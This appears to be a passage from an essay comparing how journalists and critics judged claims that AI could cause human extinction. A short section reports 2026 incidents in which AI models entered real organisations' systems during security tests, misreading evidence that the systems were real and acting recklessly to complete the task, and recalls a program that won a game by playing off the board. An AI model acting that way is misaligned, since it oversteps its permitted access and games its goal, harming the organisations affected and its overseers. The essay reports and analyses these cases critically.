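Bostrom uses arithmetic to answer doubts about how likely the danger is. He imagines a future with trillions of digital minds and gives it a one per cent chance. On his figures, lowering an existential threat by only a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would do a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion people alive today. Anyone who accepts this calculation can think the danger very improbable and still make it their first priority. Few readers will accept it that easily, but Bostrom's priorities are hard to understand without it.

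A decade later, Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, also explained the risk through Bostrom, in the chapter about the closure of the Oxford institute. He gives the paperclip machine a few lines and brings back the sparrows, this time with Scronkfinkle, the fretful one-eyed bird who warns the others. Most of the chapter is about the institute itself, including its whiteboards, Nerf gun pellets and long quarrel with the university. His reason for writing this way appears in Tremlett and Ough (2025), *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, where he advised people to explain such ideas through stories, as they would in a pub, because the community's own writing can be long-winded and abstract. The drawback is that a reader of the chapter learns much more about how Bostrom's idea spread than about why it might be true, and Ough leaves the technical work on alignment for a later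 chapter.

But he did find critics who challenged the weak step. Seth Baum, of the think tank GCRI, told him that the paperclip story was an outdated kind of forecast, because AI now seems to be heading towards many systems rather than one that breaks out and takes over. Baum conceded that the technology might change direction again and make the old forecast look right. McCluskey wanted Chivers to answer this question of whether there will be one dominant system or many. Having many systems would not guarantee safety, though, because they might share the same fault.

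Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the institute, made a broader objection. She told Ough that we should stop sorting existential risks into separate categories and look at the level of risk that institutions and their incentives create across the whole system. Ough's own book sorts the risks this way, with chapters on asteroids, solar storms, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI. This arrangement makes worry about AI look less eccentric than it does in O'Connell's book, but it also tempts readers to rank the dangers. The Spectator's review, *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* (2025), did so, complaining that Ough gave AI too many chapters and that the other threats were much more dangerous. An asteroid killed the dinosaurs, after all, while nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave. Khatchadourian reports Bostrom's answer to this kind of argument,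 which is that no species can go through extinction twice, so we can't judge from the past how likely it is. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds the lack of precedent comforting, though it gives no reason to expect disaster from AI.

### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found "biased reasoning", a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and "recklessness" in pursuit of the task. Chivers's noughts-and-crosses program is the closest of the outsiders' examples, because it also had a contest to win and played off the board to win it. The King Midas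 story fits less well, because no instruction had called for misreading the evidence. Anthropic could not trace the habit to a single cause in training, which sounds more like Soares's later description of AI systems as grown. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the rest of the extinction argument. Anthropic, which was judging its own models, found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. No person intervened during the runs, so they did not test whether a model would resist correction. Nor can a few models working separately on narrow exercises show whether one system could overpower all the others.

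## What each writer concluded about the people and their claim

### O'Connell in two minds

O'Connell was half inclined to find the fear of AI justified. He writes that he is a pessimist by temperament and thinks our inventions are more likely to destroy us than redeem us. He was never tempted by the Singularity as a paradise. The idea of a machine that might wipe out humanity "appealed to my fatalistic disposition", but he couldn't quite believe in it.

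O'Connell is still undecided at the end of the essay. At times the idea of existential risk seemed to him "a narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control", in which programmers and entrepreneurs imagine that the fate of the species is in their hands. At other times he was convinced that he was the deluded one and that Soares was "absolutely, terrifyingly right". He moves between these views without any new evidence. The first is a judgement of the believers' characters, and the second comes from a feeling that the idea is "mythologically right", because people have always built ingenious devices and destroyed things. But egomaniacs can be right about a danger, and our record with weapons is weak evidence about machines that pursue their own goals.

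O'Connell studies people as a critic studies a novel, for character, vocabulary and form, and the form he finds here is religious. Soares's hopes for a well-behaved superintelligence remind O'Connell of a God who gave up on creation long ago and now returns as software. While writing the book, O'Connell also spent a lot of time with Catholic priests in Ireland for a project he never published. He told The Millions that this was probably why he saw the connection, though that doesn't mean he imagined it.

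O'Connell reads most closely the phrase "default path", from Soares's remark that "without people like us pushing this agenda, the default path is surely doom". He later learned that it is a computing term for the list of directories where an operating system looks for a program to run. He came to see in it a whole view of reality, with the world as a system of commands that strict logic will either destroy or save. He writes that this was exactly the apocalypse a computer programmer would imagine.

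Soares probably meant much less. In ordinary English the default is what happens if nobody acts, and the first half of his sentence states that condition. He had just said that he hoped to raise awareness until AI researchers began to worry, which is a plan for changing people's minds rather than a piece of logic. O'Connell had better evidence in Soares's remark that for now you can run a human being only on a "quantity of meat", which does treat a person as a program. Even so, metaphors are a poor guide to belief. O'Connell himself told The Millions that his ignorance of science was, he hoped, "a feature of the book rather than a bug", although he instinctively rejects the idea that minds are computers. He should have paid attention to the word "surely", because Soares gives no reason for it in the essay.

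O'Connell defended his ignorance by saying that he might be the best person to write the book because he knew nothing about the subject. This is more reasonable than it sounds. He said that nothing he heard from the transhumanists was completely illogical, but that the end result was "always completely insane". A logician might agree that when valid steps lead to an absurd conclusion, a premise is probably false, and that we can suspect this before we know which one. Each uncertain step also makes the conclusion less likely. Someone who thinks each of four independent steps is 80 per cent likely should give the conclusion a probability of about 41 per cent, and if each step is 50 per cent likely, about 6 per cent. A 6 per cent chance of human extinction would still be dreadful, so O'Connell's suspicion is a reason to lower the estimate but not to stop thinking about the risk.

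### Chivers's small probability

In the passage reprinted by Marginal Revolution, Chivers writes that he doesn't think AI will definitely destroy humanity, but he doesn't think it's so unlikely that we can ignore it either. He sees a "small but non-negligible probability" of something narrower, that people will one day look back and think Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their online circle saved the world. Those people would be right only if the danger had been real and the rationalists had helped to avert it, so the danger alone should be at least as likely. He gives no number for either, and "non-negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in ten, which would justify very different policies.

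Chivers also had conflicting attitudes to the risk, and he examined them with internal double crux, an exercise that CFAR teaches. A person imagines two conflicting attitudes as two people who disagree, lets each explain itself, and looks for the belief that the disagreement depends on. Chivers warned readers that this sounded "a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insisted that it wasn't. McCluskey, in his *Book review*, thought the description really great, though he estimated that it covered about 3 per cent of what CFAR teaches. He was puzzled that Chivers hadn't connected the exercise with his own seven chapters on bias, which end with the discouraging point that knowing about biases can make people more biased.

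O'Connell described a similar conflict between gut feeling and argument but had no method for working through it. Chivers had one, but it came from the community whose central claim he was judging. This is less circular than it sounds, because the method doesn't determine whether the feeling or the argument wins, and using it meant seriously considering the feeling that the whole thing is absurd. A sceptic might still wish that Chivers had discussed his doubts with somebody outside the community.

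In the later interview where he discussed YouTube, Chivers sounded less sure. He accepted Bostrom's arithmetic on the value of making extinction slightly less likely, but sometimes wondered if it was a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring it back tomorrow with ten times the money. You refuse, so the stranger offers a billion times as much, then a trillion. Eventually the promised sum is so large that, on paper, it outweighs your doubts and you ought to hand over the wallet, which Chivers calls obviously silly.

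A reader replied that Chivers was misusing the term, as people often do. Pascal's mugging is about probabilities below roughly one in a trillion, the reader wrote, and a better name for his worry might be "conjunctive arguments", meaning arguments that need several things to be true at once. The reader is right about Chivers's own estimate, since a risk he considers non-negligible is far more likely than one in a trillion. But a donor faces a different question, which is how likely a particular donation is to prevent the catastrophe. That chance could be minute even if the catastrophe is quite likely, and Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of one per cent is far below one in a trillion. If "conjunctive arguments" is the right name, Chivers's worry is much the same as O'Connell's about logical steps and insane results.

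Chivers gives money to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and is happy that it goes to malaria prevention and deworming instead of AI. He thinks AI safety research is important, but that his donations help fight malaria and would make no difference to large research institutes. This is consistent with his verdict, because a problem can be serious even if a small donor can't do much about it.

Fatherhood led the two men to different questions. O'Connell had started thinking about human frailty when his son was born. He agreed with the transhumanists that it's "bullshit that we have to die", though living as information in the cloud seemed to him worse than death. Chivers's two children are among the people the forecast is about. Crowley had suggested that they would not die of old age, which could mean that a machine kills them first or that it cures ageing, and Chivers hopes it comes true "in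 a good way". He needs a probability because he wants to know what will happen to his children, whereas O'Connell was asking how to live with the knowledge of death, which no forecast about AI would answer.

### Whether the religious comparison matters

Aaronson, in his *Book review*, praises Chivers as nearly the only outsider to judge the rationalists' ideas "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He credits much of this to Chivers's training in philosophy and his habit of making sure he can repeat an argument correctly before he attacks it. O'Connell does worse on this test, though it isn't quite fair to him, because he does ask whether the claim is true. He has no way to find out, so he judges it instead by the kind of claim it is, and he mentions the "obviously religious foundations" of the Singularity alongside its problems of plausibility, as though they were a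 further objection.

This argument has some merit. People have often predicted the end of the world on bad evidence, and the predictions gave them a purpose and a place among the saved. If similar wishes explain why programmers believe a superintelligence is coming, their belief alone should not persuade anyone else. That matters for readers who rely on Soares's sincerity or Musk's fame. O'Connell makes a sharper point with the phrase "binary eschatology." Most technologies bring neither salvation nor ruin, so a forecast that allows only those two outcomes deserves suspicion.

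The fullest reply comes from Davis, whose email to Metz appears in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. Davis wrote that people who worry about AI put it in the same genre as global warming or an asteroid strike, and that judging beliefs by their literary genre is a mistake. He had felt the temptation himself as a teenager, when he wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were a lot like religious stories of salvation, only more plausible. He also asked why Yudkowsky had so much more influence than Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose promises of immortality fit the religious pattern much better, and answered that Yudkowsky's philosophy of reasoning seemed credible to people who already spoke the language of science. Davis still thought it legitimate to report that tech workers shared an ideology and acted on it.

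Vassar gave Davis and Metz a less flattering explanation when they met that October. He speculated that the market for apocalyptic warnings had grown faster than anyone could earn credit for correct predictions, and said that Kurzweil's predictions had done far better than Yudkowsky's. If he is right, the idea spread partly because people are drawn to predictions of doom.

Davis has the better argument about whether the claim is true. Any accurate warning that everyone might die would sound apocalyptic, so the resemblance can't help us tell a true warning from a false one. The promise of paradise is more suspicious, because AI could be dangerous without also being our salvation. The community can answer that a machine powerful enough to kill everyone could also do enormous good, but this explains the lack of outcomes between extinction and paradise only if one system becomes far stronger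 than everything else, an assumption McCluskey called controversial. The religious comparison can draw a reader's attention to that assumption but can't show whether it is true.

The opposite worry about Chivers is that he liked the rationalists too much to judge them. Aaronson answers that Chivers constantly challenged the people he met, often with points that would have refuted their worldview if they had held up, and that the rationalists relished it. That shows he asked hard questions, but not that he would have noticed a weak answer. McCluskey praised the book as a close substitute for a collaboration between Chivers and Yudkowsky, though few journalists would want to seem that close to their subject. Aaronson had also heard of rationalists who gave copies to their relatives to explain how they had chosen to spend their lives, so the book is probably both accurate about their beliefs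 and kind to them.

Aaronson's case shows how easily liking people gets mixed up with agreeing with them. He lists four reasons for drawing closer to the rationalists: their support when feminist bloggers attacked him, the rapid progress of machine learning, Scott Alexander's writing and some interesting research papers. He says he learned who his friends were from the first, but nothing about whether AI is dangerous. A commenter replied that friends and good blog posts were fine reasons to join a social club, but that an intellectual movement called for something more. Chivers may have lost his detachment about the people, but he seems to have kept a good deal of it about their claim. Soares had said that doing nothing would certainly lead to doom, while Chivers claimed only that doom was too likely to ignore, and he sent his money elsewhere.

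### Marantz, Becker and Watkins

Later writers divide in the same way. In *Among the AI Doomsayers*, Marantz (2024) reported on the community for the New Yorker. One reader in the effective altruism movement found the article honest, balanced and funny, and noted that it took no position on AI safety. Crowley, who appears in it, complained that it concentrated on the people rather than their ideas. He had seen a reporter do it differently when he guided Chivers through the community. His complaint is reasonable for readers who want to know whether to worry. But a reporter who can't settle the question does less harm by leaving it open than by hinting at an answer through descriptions of people's clothes.

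Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, had the scientific training that O'Connell lacked. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's hopes for AI, immortality and life in space. In its closing lines, which Fanning quotes in *Yes We Can*, Becker calls these visions "all but impossible". He passes Aaronson's test because he judges whether the visions are true. He also finds them offensive. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Hendrix remarks to him that about 130 pages in, he is writing about eugenics, racism and sexism among rationalists and effective altruists. A writer can therefore use both of Aaronson's scales, as long as judging offensiveness doesn't replace judging truth.

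Becker takes on too many targets at once. His argument that Mars is a hopeless place to live has no bearing on whether an AI with a misspecified goal could be dangerous. According to a review in Lawfare, he believes that people see their real political choices only when they accept physical limits. This is a good answer to anyone who expects limitless energy and endless life, but a much weaker one to people who want to put limits on AI. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, an admiring review, calls Yudkowsky a cheerleader for artificial general intelligence, although he campaigns against anyone building it. Clark made a similar mistake about O'Connell's book, which also grouped the hopeful with the fearful. According to Fanning's summary, Becker cites experts who doubt that anyone can make AI's goals compatible with ours, which if anything supports the worry about AI.

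The community's response to Becker could also be lazy. One effective altruist summarised the book chapter by chapter in a post titled *More Everything Forever*, and called it the "now familiar leftist critique" they had expected. Familiar critiques can be correct, and calling a critique familiar classifies it by type, just as the religious comparison does.

Watkins (2025), in the New Statesman essay *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, goes furthest in interpreting what the fear of AI means. He argues that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that, in his view, Yudkowsky's real subject was death. Watkins borrows the literary critic Frank Kermode's idea that people imagine apocalypses because they live in the middle of history and want it to have the shape of a story. He connects this with Yudkowsky's grief for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 at 19, and contrasts Yudkowsky with Simone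 Weil, the philosopher and mystic who taught that we should accept death. Watkins ends by saying that he can't tell us if AI will kill us all, but that Yudkowsky "was never writing about that in the first place".

Watkins is perceptive about the grief, and Yudkowsky's hatred of death does help to explain why he once hoped for so much from AI, but it explains his fear less well. Yudkowsky longed for a machine that would abolish death, so he had a strong motive to keep believing in it, yet he concluded that it would kill everyone. Kermode's theory can cover this as well, since a catastrophe also gives history an ending, but it fits hope and despair equally well, so it doesn't explain much about why Yudkowsky moved from one to the other. O'Connell reads the fear in a similar way, but he allowed that Soares might be right. Watkins says he can't rule out the danger, but he still reads a book about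 that danger as if its subject were something else.

### September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the AI industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Chivers (2026) covered the resignation for the news site Semafor in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. The next day, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, he reported that leading researchers had backed the warning. One was Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who had left quantum computing for AI safety. In 2016 Christiano had written an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic. He now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Both articles reported other people's opinions,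 so they don't show whether Chivers had raised his own estimate.

Warnings from people inside the AI companies make it harder to dismiss the fear as the fantasy of "cloistered" geeks, as O'Connell was sometimes tempted to do. These insiders know things about their systems that Soares, working outside the companies, could not have known, though they can also share a mistake. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that a colleague of Coxon's who still worked at Anthropic agreed with him, while security experts argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the industry's growing alarm and the struggle to turn warnings into action.

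O'Connell responded on 19 September with a column in the Irish Times, *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us*. According to the newspaper's summary, apocalyptic ideas feed "a viciously recursive AI hype cycle" and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". Becker had hinted at something similar the year before in the title of his Atlantic review of Yudkowsky and Soares, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Karpf calls the review scathing and deserved in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. The charge could be true even if nobody is lying. Coxon gave up a job over his warning, and investors might still take it as a sign of how powerful the technology is. They could do so whether the warning was true or false, so its usefulness to the industry is not evidence against it.
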